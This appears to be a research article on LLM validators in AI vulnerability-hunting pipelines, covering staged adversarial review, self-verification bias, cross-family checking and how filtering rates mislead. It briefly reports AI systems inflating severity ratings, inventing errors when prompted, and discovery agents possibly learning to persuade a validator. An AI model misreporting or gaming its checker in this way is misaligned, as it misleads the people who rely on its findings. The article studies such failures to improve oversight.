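Telling a validator to refute a claim may lead it to reject the claim for a poor reason, just as asking a reviewer for more errors may lead it to invent some. In Agarwal's pipeline, every attacking agent once rejected a real flaw in the lcms2 colour-management library.

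### The four stages of Refute-or-Promote

Agarwal's pipeline, Refute-or-Promote, combines all three kinds of opposition. At least three discovery agents first search different parts of a project, each with different background material, such as past defects or a list of recently changed code. Before reporting a candidate flaw, an agent must explain why the flaw might not be exploitable. The candidate then goes through four stages.

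| Stage | Who argues that the flaw is real | Who attacks the claim | What the attackers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One agent | Two agents | The claim only |
| B | Two agents, one with the full record and one starting fresh | Three agents, including one from a more capable tier | One sees the full record, one sees only the claim, and the more capable one sees a selected summary |
| C | Nobody, because the claim must pass a practical test | Agents that challenge the severity rating | The candidate after testing |
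| D | Nobody | One or more agents from another model family | A short summary and the places in the code to start from |

A candidate passes stage A only if neither attacker finds a refutation in the code and the supporting agent can describe a plausible way to exploit the flaw. The supporting agent is meant to protect real flaws from hasty rejection. It works in parallel with the attackers, who never see its reasoning in stage A, so neither side can pressure the other into conceding.

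Stage B gives its agents different amounts of information. An attacker with the full record can challenge the details of the argument, while one with only the claim has to work out the problem from scratch. Agarwal gives a fresh agent's disagreement more weight than agreement among agents that have read the same record.

Agarwal added the tests in stage C after ten dedicated reviewers endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library. The severity reviews in this stage lowered the rating in eight of nine measured cases. A candidate with a strong theoretical case can go on to stage D without a successful test, but the pipeline flags it.

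Before stage D, most of the agents in the documented campaigns were Claude models. In the campaign on libfuse, a library for building file systems, the outside critic was OpenAI's Codex. If a critic disproves only part of a claim, the candidate returns to an earlier stage for revision. An orchestrating agent moves candidates between stages, and a person reviews the final findings and can overrule the agents.

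### What the other family caught

Across all of Agarwal's campaigns, the cross-family critic rejected about five candidates. Agarwal gives this as about 3% of all rejections, but five out of roughly 135 is closer to 4%. The share is small partly because the critic came last and saw only candidates that the other agents had not rejected. About 36 candidates survived the whole pipeline. Assuming the critic reviewed all of them, it rejected about one in eight of the candidates it saw.

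The critic also checked proposed repairs. In the libfuse campaign, it found errors in 3 of 19 fixes that the first family had approved, or about 16%. With so few fixes, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 40%. The critic also found three bugs that the first family's reviewers had missed. Additional Claude agents in the same campaign had not caught these problems either. A strict ban on validators reporting new problems would have lost those three bugs unless the harness had sent them back for discovery.

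A case from wolfSSL, another encryption library, shows that correcting a shared error doesn't always require a different model family. Agarwal's agents were checking whether the library properly erased private keys for ML-DSA, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. Three agents read the same specification and made the same mistake about byte order, the order in which a computer stores the parts of a number. An attacking agent that started fresh noticed the error.

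That agent belonged to the same family, so the shared mistake was not built into every model in the family. But it came from a more capable tier and was told to attack the claim, and either difference could explain its success.

### Why the results don't isolate a cause

Agarwal developed the protocol while using it. The libfuse campaign, which produced the figures on fixes and missed bugs, took place before the four stages were final. One experienced operator ran all the campaigns, chose the targets and sometimes overruled the agents. The operator also worked out afterwards which stage had rejected each candidate, and nobody independently checked this. The operator's skill, and what they learned during the campaigns, may account for some of the success.

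Song's experiments offer less support for the design than Agarwal suggests. Agarwal cites the original result on fresh contexts, which Song has since narrowed. To support a staged pipeline, Agarwal also cites the finding that extra rounds make reviews worse, but a four-stage pipeline has extra rounds too. The stages may avoid the problem by using new agents and asking them about one specific claim, but Song did not test this.

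Agarwal never removed one part of the pipeline to see how the results changed. The critic in stage D came from a different model family than the earlier reviewers, but it also worked from a short summary and made an independent critique. To measure what the change of model family added, Agarwal would have needed to give a fresh Claude agent the same summary and instructions, then compare its verdicts with the critic's on the same candidates.

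## Whether a different model family makes a better validator

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues at New York University (2025) ran a cleaner test than Agarwal's. Using questions with known answers, they gave the same kind of material to many validators and varied how closely the validators were related to the model that produced it. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from another family check them. Experiments in 2026 with stronger models complicate this result, because the better validator was often simply the more capable model.

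### The experiment

Lu and colleagues used 37 open models, whose weights anyone can download. The models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters (individual weights). Each model acted as a solver, which answers questions, and as a validator, which reasons about a question and a proposed answer and then returns "correct" or "incorrect".

The questions came from nine benchmarks. Three were synthetic: Sudoku puzzles, small logic formulas to satisfy, and products of 4×4 matrices. Two tested math, GSM8K (school word problems) and AIME (a competition for strong high-school students). The other four tested common sense, graduate-level science, and general knowledge of the sciences and social sciences.

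The researchers compared how well each validator checked its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from models in other families.

### Verifier gain

Because accuracy can make a validator that accepts everything look good, Lu and colleagues also measured verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − the solver's accuracy

The solver's accuracy is the base rate, so the gain is how much the share of correct answers rises once the validator's rejections are removed. Suppose a solver gets 50 of 100 answers right, and the validator accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. It accepts 45 right answers and 20 wrong ones, which gives a precision of 69% and a gain of 19 points. If the validator accepted only 20% of the wrong answers, it would accept 45 right and 10 wrong, which gives a precision of 82% and a gain of 32 points.

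Precision is also the probability that the final answer is right when a harness keeps asking the solver for new answers until the validator accepts one. In the first example, each attempt has a 45% chance of producing a right answer that the validator accepts, a 20% chance of producing a wrong answer that it accepts, and a 35% chance of being rejected. A rejection only leads to another attempt, so the accepted answer is right 45 times out of 65.

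This calculation treats all questions as equally hard. If the solver always got half the questions right and the other half wrong, resampling would not help, because any answer the validator accepted on the hard half would still be wrong. Lu and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on 144 pairings of solver and validator, allowing up to ten attempts per question. Verifier gain correlated well with the actual improvement, and more strongly at ten attempts than at three. The correlation shows that verifier gain is good at ranking pairs, which is how the researchers used it.

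Verifier gain doesn't measure the share of real flaws a validator rejects, which is important for a pipeline that looks for security flaws. It depends on the ratio between the acceptance rates for real and wrong candidates, so a validator that accepts 9% of real candidates and 4% of wrong ones has the same gain as one that accepts 90% and 40%. When a harness can ask for another answer, the stricter validator only requires more attempts. But a security pipeline usually discards rejected candidates, so the stricter validator would throw away 91% of the real flaws.

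### Checking one's own answers, a relative's and a stranger's

Self-checking gave the smallest gains, and more accurate solvers benefited no more from it than less accurate ones. Gains were somewhat larger when the validator was another model from the solver's family, and largest when it came from a different family. Models that were better at solving the questions more often accepted wrong answers from themselves or others in their family, but accepted wrong answers from other families slightly less often.

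Some of the difference in gains comes from how accurate the solver already is. A validator that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a gain of 32 points when the solver is right half the time, but only about 8 points when the solver is right 90% of the time, because there is little left to improve. When a strong model checks its own answers, the solver is also strong. When it checks other families, many of the solvers are weaker, so its average gain would be higher even if its error rates stayed the same.

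The false acceptance rates avoid this problem but have a related one, since a strong solver's mistakes may be harder to spot. An earlier comparison of fifteen models found exactly that, according to Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*

Some of the model families in the experiment were also closely related. The main comparison covered 21 models in four groups: Llama3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. The models in the DeepSeek group are versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its own R1 model, so three of the four groups derive from Qwen. Lu and colleagues also counted the versions of a model before and after its final training as different families. Their result is therefore better evidence for choosing a validator with different training than for choosing one from a different company.

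### Why a model accepts its own mistakes

Lu and colleagues suspected that validators favour reasoning that resembles their own. They converted each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the solver's solutions were to the validator's. Validators accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were closer. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. But accurate models may resemble each other partly because correct solutions do, so similarity could again be a proxy for the solver's ability.

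*Chain-of-Models* (2026) recounts that Panickssery and colleagues showed a related bias in 2024, in which models that grade text prefer their own even when another model's is better. A model may also rate its own text highly because it really is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes later studies that used tasks with checkable answers to distinguish bias from deserved high ratings.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest evidence on mistakes. They collected wrong answers to questions about medical images from six open models, then had each model judge all of them in a fresh context, without knowing which model had produced which answer. Because every answer was wrong, no model could favour its own answers for being better. The statistical analysis also accounted for how lenient each validator generally was and how hard each model's errors generally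 were to catch, which Lu and colleagues' averages mix together.

All six models still accepted their own errors more readily than comparable errors from other models, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a validator that accepts half of other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own. The models were small and the task had little to do with code, but the experiment shows that hiding the author and clearing the context do not remove the effect.

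The bias can occur even when a model doesn't recognise its own style. When Jin and colleagues hid a wrong answer and asked the question again, the new answer repeated the old error, or was compatible with it, in 79% of cases. A validator that would make the same mistake when working from scratch is likely to accept it in a report.

Lu and colleagues also proposed that some models already check their work before they answer. They searched the solvers' output for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. A separate self-check gave some improvement to the Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models but almost none to the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. A keyword search can't show whether a model really checked anything, but the explanation is plausible. The errors left in a self-checking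 model's answers are the ones its own checks missed, so another check by the same model is likely to miss many of them too.

Discovery agents in security pipelines probably resemble the self-checking models. Cloudflare's agents, for example, must include a test with every report, so a wrong report has already passed considerable checking by the model that wrote it.

### What reasoning training changes

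Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after their final training, which included rewarding the models for reaching correct answers after long reasoning. The training raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5 solvers by 8.2% and of Qwen3 solvers by 35.4%. It also made both groups accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from checking themselves. Both groups, especially Qwen3, became better at validating answers from other model families.

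Self-checking gains must have dropped partly because the solvers improved and left less to correct, but that doesn't explain the higher false acceptance rate. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) fits the pattern. In its tests, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model was a weaker judge of its own answers than a Qwen model of similar size.

Training can also improve self-checking if it teaches a skill that the model doesn't practise when solving problems. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models to work through a program step by step and predict its output. A model then wrote several solutions to a programming problem, predicted the output of each on the problem's sample tests, and submitted the one it expected to pass the most. This raised the share of correct submissions by up to 5.5 percentage points,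 although the same model wrote and checked the solutions. The sample tests came with their correct outputs, so the model only had to work out what its code did and compare the result with them.

Jin and colleagues got a similar effect without any training. They had the model answer the question again without seeing the first answer, then turn the difference between the two answers into a narrow question about the image. A fresh instance answered that question without seeing either earlier answer, and its observation decided the verdict. This reduced false acceptances by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that kept the proposed answer hidden. So a validator's procedure can provide some of the independence that developers seek from a second model family.

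### Which tasks gain most

Validation helped most with Sudoku, logic formulas, school word problems and competition mathematics, and less with factual questions and matrix products. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one in each kind of task. Anyone can confirm a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, which is much easier than filling the grid. Someone who doesn't know a fact will find it as hard to confirm as to recall, and the usual way to check a matrix product is to calculate it again.

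Security findings contain claims of both kinds. A validator can confirm that an input crashes a program by running it, or that a length check exists by finding it in the code. If a library's source is unavailable, judging whether an undocumented function is safe to call from two threads at once is closer to factual recall. The evidence from Lu and colleagues suggests that even a validator from another family would add less for claims like this.

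### Stronger checkers and code review

The later experiments mostly support using an outside checker but don't clearly show why it works. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had small models answer each mathematics problem four times. When the answers differed, a checker examined the competing solutions and could overrule the most common answer.

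When the small models checked their own solutions, accuracy fell by 2.2 to 3.3 points on the three benchmarks, though the smallest drop could have been due to chance. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, given the same instructions and solutions, raised accuracy by 3.5 to 5.9 points. A small model's approval of its own solution multiplied the odds that the solution was right by 1.6 and 1.3 on the two benchmarks for which the researchers report this figure. Approval by gpt-oss-120b multiplied the odds by about 12 to 49.

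One self-check shows how little the extra reading helped. In the problem, a girl was paid for each time she mowed the lawn after the first four, but the proposed solution counted pay for every mowing. The small model quoted the condition word for word and then marked the solution as consistent with it.

The outside checker came from another family, but it was also about ten to thirty times the size of the solvers and had reasoning training. Agrawal and colleagues say they can't tell which difference mattered. They also didn't test the large model alone on the original problems. If it had beaten the combined system, it would have been simpler and more effective to have it solve the problems directly.

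*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions with two much stronger models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems and reviewed both its own solutions and the other model's without running the code. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
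|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

A change of family was not enough by itself, since cross-family review won in only one of the two rows, where Claude, the stronger programmer on these problems, was the reviewer. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 that were failing and broke 13 that had worked. Even after Claude's review, GPT-5.5's programs did slightly worse than the ones Claude wrote alone.

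GPT-5.5 improved its own programs by 12.9 points when it reviewed them, so a strong model can benefit from checking its own work. Claude gained nothing from self-review, but it had taken more than twice as long to write each program, and Xiang and colleagues suggest that it had already done most of the checking while writing. That agrees with Lu and colleagues' explanation of why self-checking models gain so little.

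The reviewers in this experiment had to return a complete program, so they could break one that already worked. A validator that only accepts or rejects findings can't do that, but it can make the corresponding mistake of rejecting a real one.

The results of Song's review experiment also differed by type of material. When both reviewers saw only the work, a fresh instance of Claude had an F1 score of 40.7% on Claude's own code, compared with 29.8% for GPT-5.4. On technical tutorials, Claude scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 40.7%. The experiment included only ten pieces of each type, and Song did not test these differences for significance, but they do not support the idea that code in particular needs a reviewer from another family.

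A more capable model isn't always a better checker either. Pavlíček and colleagues built a fact-checking system in which two models propose quotations for and against a claim, and an auditing model judges what each quotation establishes without seeing which side proposed it. Ordinary code then uses those judgments to derive a verdict or decline to give one. The verdicts depended heavily on which model did the auditing and hardly at all on which models proposed the quotations. But using a larger auditor or one from another family didn't make the verdicts more reliable, and between 77% and 81% were correct in every arrangement.

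The auditor had all the evidence in that experiment, so differences in the models' knowledge may have mattered less than in a mathematics test. The larger models also left claims undecided more often. Working alone on the same 300 claims, a 9-billion-parameter model gave 186 correct verdicts, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family gave 156.

In *Viva La Vida*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) had leading models search for a proof of an open mathematical problem and judge the results. Twelve proofs reached the judges. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro approved three, each of which claimed to settle the problem, and GPT-5.4 rejected all three. Ten of the twelve proofs came from a prover that ran on Gemini, so the approvals could reflect a bias towards its own output. They could also be ordinary errors that a second Gemini review would have caught. The study had no repeated reviews by a single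 model for comparison, and no expert ruled on the three proofs.

A developer choosing a second family also has to find out what kinds of mistakes it makes. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) tested small models as plan checkers and found that Mistral-7B accepted about 71% of the wrong plans. A validator that lenient would let through more false findings than a fresh instance of a stricter model, however different its training was.

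### From single answers to long investigations

Lu and colleagues tested models that were small by current standards, on questions with one short answer that a program or an answer key could mark. Their validators made a single judgement from the text they received. A validator in a security pipeline may spend many steps reading a repository, compiling code and trying inputs, and the claims it judges rarely have an answer key.

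A validator's model family can matter less when the validator has access to evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026), a paper on checking long agent tasks, gives several reasons why a model can usefully check its own work. Several attempts at the same task expose disagreements. The checking instance can then focus on one disputed claim and look up or recalculate something the original attempts left out. Similarly, in SonicWall's constructed example, a Claude agent corrected a Claude model's mistake once it could search for the function's callers.

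However, an agent chooses which files to open. If it assumes, like the discovery model, that a certain kind of caller can't matter, it may never open the file that would prove otherwise, and more tools won't help. None of these experiments measured how often that happens. Comparing a validator from another family with a fresh instance of the discovery model could show this for a particular pipeline, but only if the two had similar ability, the same tools and the same budget, and kept the same share of the real candidates.

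## How filtering rates are counted and what they show

A company can measure a filtering rate just by counting how many candidates each stage removes, but to measure a validator's error rates it has to know which candidates are real. Filtering rates are therefore much easier to publish. A high filtering rate doesn't show that the validator is accurate, because an inaccurate validator can also remove many candidates, and a pipeline removes some candidates for reasons unrelated to whether they are real.

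### Cloudflare's counts

Cloudflare gave these running totals in June 2026:

| Point in the pipeline | Findings | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Raw candidates from the discovery harness | 20,799 | |
| After validation in the discovery harness | 12,057 | −8,742 |
| After findings from another harness join | 13,841 | +1,784 |
| After the removal of duplicates | 8,399 | −5,442 |
| After the removal of misrouted and low-risk findings | 7,245 | −1,154 |

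After the first stage, 58% of the raw candidates remained. The other 42% included candidates that the checking agent disproved, but also duplicates, plausible candidates waiting for a person to reproduce them, and bugs that Cloudflare deliberately sent elsewhere. Cloudflare reports an 11% rejection rate for this stage. If that figure covers the same 20,799 candidates, the agent disproved about 2,300 of the 8,742 that dropped out.

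Dividing the 7,245 final findings by the 20,799 raw candidates gives 35%, which matches Cloudflare's statement that the pipeline reduces lifetime candidates by roughly 65%. However, the 7,245 may include some of the 1,784 from the other harness, which were never among the 20,799. If all 1,784 reached the end, only 5,461 of the raw candidates did, or 26%. The true survival rate is therefore between 26% and 35%.

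Even a corrected figure would count repeated findings along with wrong ones. If three agents report the same real flaw, merging their reports removes two correct findings. For a single scan of a typical repository, Cloudflare describes a 20% reduction, from about 100 candidates to 80 distinct bugs. The lifetime reduction is probably larger partly because repeated scans find the same flaws again. Scanning the same code more often can raise the filtering rate without any change to the validator.

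The counts also don't isolate the second model's contribution. The first and largest cut appears to come before that model checks anything. Of the 6,596 findings removed afterwards, 5,442 were duplicates. Cloudflare describes the other 1,154, or 14% of the findings that remained after merging, as misattributed findings, latent risks and suggestions for extra protection. Many of these could be real faults, so the second model may have caught hundreds of false findings or almost none.

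### Why a filtering rate is not precision

With b for the base rate, t for the true acceptance rate and f for the false acceptance rate, as before:

survival rate = (b × t) + ((1 − b) × f)

filtering rate = 1 − survival rate

The first term of the survival rate is the real candidates that the validator accepts, and the second is the wrong ones. Precision is the first term divided by the whole sum, so two validators can have the same sum and very different precision. Suppose that two validators each check 2,000 candidates, half of them real:

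| Validator | Real accepted | Wrong accepted | Survival rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95% of real candidates and 20% of wrong ones | 950 | 200 | 57.5% | 83% |
| Accepts 57.5% of candidates at random | 575 | 575 | 57.5% | 50% |

The random validator filters out as many candidates as the good one, but it leaves precision at the base rate and rejects 425 real findings instead of 50. A validator could also do worse than chance. With this base rate and survival rate, precision could be anywhere from 13%, if the validator accepted every wrong candidate, to 87%, if it accepted every real one. Cloudflare's survival rate is almost the same, at 58%, but its precision can't be calculated because its base rate is unknown. The company Echo's reported reduction from 446 findings to 121 can't be converted into a precision either.

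The same problem affects changes over time. Cloudflare reports that its rejection rate at the first validation stage fell from 40% to 11%, while the share of candidates that survived rose from 35% to 58%. It credits the better background information that its mapping agents now give the hunters. That is plausible, since a validator with fixed error rates would reject fewer candidates if their quality improved. For the good validator in the table, the rejection rate would fall from 40% to 11% if the base rate rose from 53% to 92%, and precision would rise from 84% to 98%.

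A more lenient validator would produce the same fall in the rejection rate. If the base rate stayed at 53% but the validator began to accept 98% of real candidates and 79% of wrong ones, it would also reject 11%, and precision would drop from 84% to 59%. The hunters may also have become better at convincing this particular validator.

A developer could test for leniency by saving a batch of old candidates with known answers and giving them to the current validator. If it still rejects as many of the wrong ones, it has not become more lenient on that kind of candidate. People would have to check new candidates to find out whether they are better or just more persuasive. Cloudflare tests changes to its instructions on a held-back repository, but it measures how many combinations of code area and attack class a run covers, which evaluates the search rather than the validator.

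Software failures can change the rate too. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a whole batch of findings if the call to the model fails, times out or returns a malformed answer. This avoids losing real findings, but it counts unchecked findings as survivors. Cloudflare warns that a temporary error from a model supplier can also arrive as ordinary text and look like a finished task. A useful count would list failed checks separately from acceptances.

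### Refute-or-Promote's rejection rates

Agarwal reports that Refute-or-Promote rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. Stage A rejected about 63% of the candidates and stage B about 42% of the rest, according to the operator's own count, made after the campaigns.

These shares don't fit the other totals well. They would leave about 37 candidates after stage B, and about 36 survived the whole pipeline, so stages C and D could have rejected only about one. Yet the critic from another model family rejected about five in stage D alone. Agarwal notes that some campaigns ran several waves of discovery and that the merged stage counts don't decrease steadily. The 79% is a reasonable estimate of how much the pipeline removed, but the figures for individual stages are too rough to compare their contributions.

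In the later lcms2 and wolfSSL campaigns, which used the settled protocol, the pipeline rejected 25 of 30 candidates, or 83%. Because there were so few candidates, the 95% confidence interval, a range of underlying rates compatible with the result, is wide, from 66% to 93%. Both the rate and the interval describe how often the pipeline rejects candidates, not how often those rejections are correct. A mistaken rejection, such as when every attacking agent dismissed a real lcms2 flaw, would raise the rate as much as a correct one.

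Agarwal instead uses acceptance by outsiders as evidence of quality. The findings led to four CVE identifiers (entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities) and to eight security-related fixes that projects merged without a CVE. Because the outsiders had no reason to share the agents' assumptions, their acceptance is good evidence that particular findings were real. But they never saw the roughly 135 rejected candidates. A merged fix is also weaker evidence than a confirmed vulnerability, because maintainers may accept a harmless improvement. The status of two of the wolfSSL fixes is in dispute.

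### Tests with known answers

Researchers have measured both acceptance rates for models that filter alerts from static-analysis tools. These tools search source code for risky patterns without running it, and they typically report many problems that aren't there. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 433 alerts from the advertising software of Tencent, a Chinese company. Developers and then separate code reviewers had judged each alert, and 105 of the alerts described real bugs.

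Two of the tested filters removed similar shares of the alerts but kept very different shares of the real bugs. Alibaba's Qwen-3-Coder, given a few worked examples, removed about 64% of the alerts and kept 59% of the real bugs, with a precision of 40%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given much more of the surrounding code, removed about 68% of the alerts and kept 84% of the real bugs, with a precision of 63%.

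Overall accuracy can be just as misleading. LineVul, an older program trained to detect vulnerabilities, rejected all 433 alerts. It was 76% accurate because 76% of the alerts were false, but it discarded every real bug. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a panel of models looked for faulty items in a grammar test. The panel agreed with human judges on 94.9% of the items but caught only 11% of the few faulty ones.

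A filter's precision in a labelled study may differ from its precision in real use. Du and colleagues left out alerts with missing code or an unresolved status, and they estimate that more than 90% of Tencent's alerts were false before these exclusions. One of the most accurate filters they tested, which combined Claude Opus 4 with static analysis of the paths through the code, accepted 88% of the real bugs and 6% of the false alerts, giving it a precision of 83% in the study. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 62% if 10% of alerts were real bugs.

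Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, gave models from three families the same 50 alerts, drawn at random from 3,426 that a tool called CodeQL had raised in real Java projects. Two of the alerts matched known fixes, and a person with six years of security experience judged the other 48, which took about 20 hours. The table shows each model's results in OpenHands, software that lets a model search through files and run commands. Two of the GPT-5 results are missing.

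| Model | Real alerts kept | False alerts rejected | Filtering rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 of 19 | 21 of 31 | 46% | 63% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 19 of 19 | 12 of 31 | 24% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 6 of 18 | 28 of 30 | 83% | 75% |

GPT-5 rejected 93.3% of the false alerts, the highest rate in this part of the study and a figure Xiong and Zhang give in their abstract. It also rejected two thirds of the real vulnerabilities. Its precision was the highest of the three models, but it accepted only eight alerts, six of them real, and the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 93%. DeepSeek had the lowest filtering rate and was the only model to keep every real alert.

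On a larger set of small programs written for testing, the best filter, Claude Sonnet 4 in the SWE-agent framework, reduced the share of harmless programs flagged as vulnerable from 98.3% to 6.3%. When Xiong and Zhang ran it on the vulnerable programs, it wrongly dismissed 22% of them. This rate varied widely by kind of flaw. It was 1% for programs that let an attacker inject database commands, but 77% for those with weak cryptography. An audit that samples only a few candidates of each kind could easily miss such a weakness in the filter.

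Human labels contain mistakes too. For a third test, two experienced programmers independently judged 50 alerts from recent C and C++ code. They disagreed on seven and settled those by discussion. The Claude filter made only two errors against the resulting labels, so its measured accuracy of 96% depends partly on how the programmers resolved their disagreements.

Some models also accepted an alert because they had noticed a different problem in the same code. In every weak-cryptography failure that Xiong and Zhang examined, for example, the code also sent internal error details to users, and the models treated that as support for the alert. A reviewer auditing a validator therefore needs to judge the exact claim in the candidate, or an acceptance for the wrong reason will count as a success.

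These studies are only indirect evidence about two-model pipelines. As Agarwal points out, a static-analysis tool applies fixed rules, while a discovery model may share the validator's training and mistakes.

### Auditing both sides of the decision

To measure a validator in use, people can check a random sample of the candidates it accepted and another of those it rejected. They should not know the validator's verdicts while they do so. The results make it possible to estimate all the missing quantities. Writing s for the survival rate, p for the share of the accepted sample that is real, and q for the share of the rejected sample that is real:

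base rate = (s × p) + ((1 − s) × q)

true acceptance rate = (s × p) ÷ base rate

false acceptance rate = (s × (1 − p)) ÷ (1 − base rate)

Suppose a validator accepts 60% of candidates. Reviewers check 200 accepted candidates and find that 160 are real, then check 200 rejected ones and find that 20 are real. The base rate is 52%, the true acceptance rate is about 92% and the false acceptance rate is 25%. If they had checked only the accepted sample, they would know that precision was 80% but not how many real flaws the validator had rejected.

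The sample of rejected candidates that reviewers check has to be fairly large, because even a small share of real flaws can add up to many when thousands of candidates are rejected. If reviewers checked 100 and found no real flaws, the share among all rejected candidates could still be almost 4%. Cloudflare's checking agent may have disproved about 2,300 candidates, and at that rate about 85 of them would be real flaws.

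Companies more often audit only the findings they intend to use. In *Xint's False Positive Rate*, Leano (2026) explains how the security company Xint arrived at its claim that fewer than a quarter of its findings are false. In a scan of OpenSSL, Xint's system flagged 411 possible vulnerabilities, 17 of them critical. A researcher tried to demonstrate those 17 and succeeded with 14, so Xint reported a false positive rate of 18%. The 95% interval runs from about 6% to 41%, and the check did not include the other 394 findings. Leano acknowledges that the rate may differ for less severe findings.

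Anthropic has had far more findings checked. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, it uses Mythos Preview and other Claude models to look for flaws in widely used software. By November 2, these models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source projects, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

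The reviewed candidates are not a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to the most severe findings, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates that the firms haven't reviewed. A random sample of the same size would have a margin of error of only about 0.6 percentage points. The rate is also not a validator's error rate, because the firms assessed what the models had reported, and it doesn't cover possible flaws that a model considered and dismissed.

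The rate also depends heavily on what counts as a confirmed finding. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is rarely reachable. By Anthropic's May 2026 update on the project, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical.

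*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability information. The ledger then listed 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones, which led Garrity to question the true positive rate, 91.4% at the time. The withdrawals don't refute that rate, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the flaw was already known or when it edits the details and creates a new entry. Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

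In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier objects that Anthropic asks people to trust its figures without releasing the details. The ledger partly addresses this. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the finding's details. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that nothing has changed. But outsiders can't use the ledger to verify the 94.2%, because it doesn't let them recheck the candidates that the security firms judged to be false.

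Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, although a slow one. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported findings by November 2. Many maintainers are short of time, so the unpatched findings aren't necessarily wrong.

### Planted flaws

Planting flaws in code lets testers know how many there are to find. Microsoft ran MDASH on a private device driver containing 21 deliberately inserted vulnerabilities. Because Microsoft had never published the code, the models are unlikely to have seen it in training. MDASH found all 21 and reported no false ones. Microsoft also ran it on older versions of two Windows components, from before known vulnerabilities were fixed, and it found 27 of 28 in one and all seven in the other.

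These are strong results for the pipeline as a whole, though the samples are small. Finding 21 of 21 is compatible with an underlying rate as low as about 85%, and Microsoft cautions that the results for past vulnerabilities don't predict how many future ones MDASH will find. The results also don't show what the validator did. If MDASH had missed a planted flaw, readers couldn't tell from the final count whether the discovery agents overlooked it or the validating agents rejected it. To distinguish the two, Microsoft would need to record which planted flaws reached validation.

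A developer can also plant wrong candidates, for example by attaching a report of a real flaw to a version of the code in which the flaw has been fixed. The validator should accept the report for the old version and reject it for the new one. These candidates can help the developer notice when a change to a model or its instructions has made the validator more lenient. They can't replace a sample of the discovery model's own mistakes, which may be harder to recognise.

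### Comparing two validators on the same candidates

None of these tests took candidates from a discovery model and compared a validator from the same family with one from another family. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, shows how much the choice of model can matter. Models from three families judged the same 100 cases, which ten people had already labelled. Claude matched the majority of the people on 99 cases, Qwen on 79 and DeepSeek on 58. The people had judged 87 of the cases to be sound, so a judge that approved every case would have matched them more often than Qwen or DeepSeek did.

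Comparing two validators in a security pipeline could take less work than a full audit, because reviewers only need to check the candidates on which the validators disagree. When both give the same verdict on a candidate, they are either both right or both wrong, so that candidate doesn't help show which validator makes fewer errors.

Suppose a fresh instance of the discovery model and a model from another family judge the same 1,000 candidates and disagree on 120. Reviewers find that 70 of the 120 are wrong and 50 are real. The other-family validator rejected 50 of the wrong ones and 30 of the real ones, and the same-family validator rejected the other 20 in each group. Switching to the other-family validator would then keep 30 more wrong findings from reaching people, but it would also reject 10 more real flaws. Whether to switch depends on how the company weighs a missed flaw against the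 time its staff would spend on a wrong report.

If reviewers checked only the candidates on which the two validators disagreed, they would miss every wrong candidate that both accepted. There could be many of these if the validators tend to make the same mistakes. To estimate how many, reviewers would also have to check a random sample of the candidates on which the validators agreed.

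## How often different models make the same mistake

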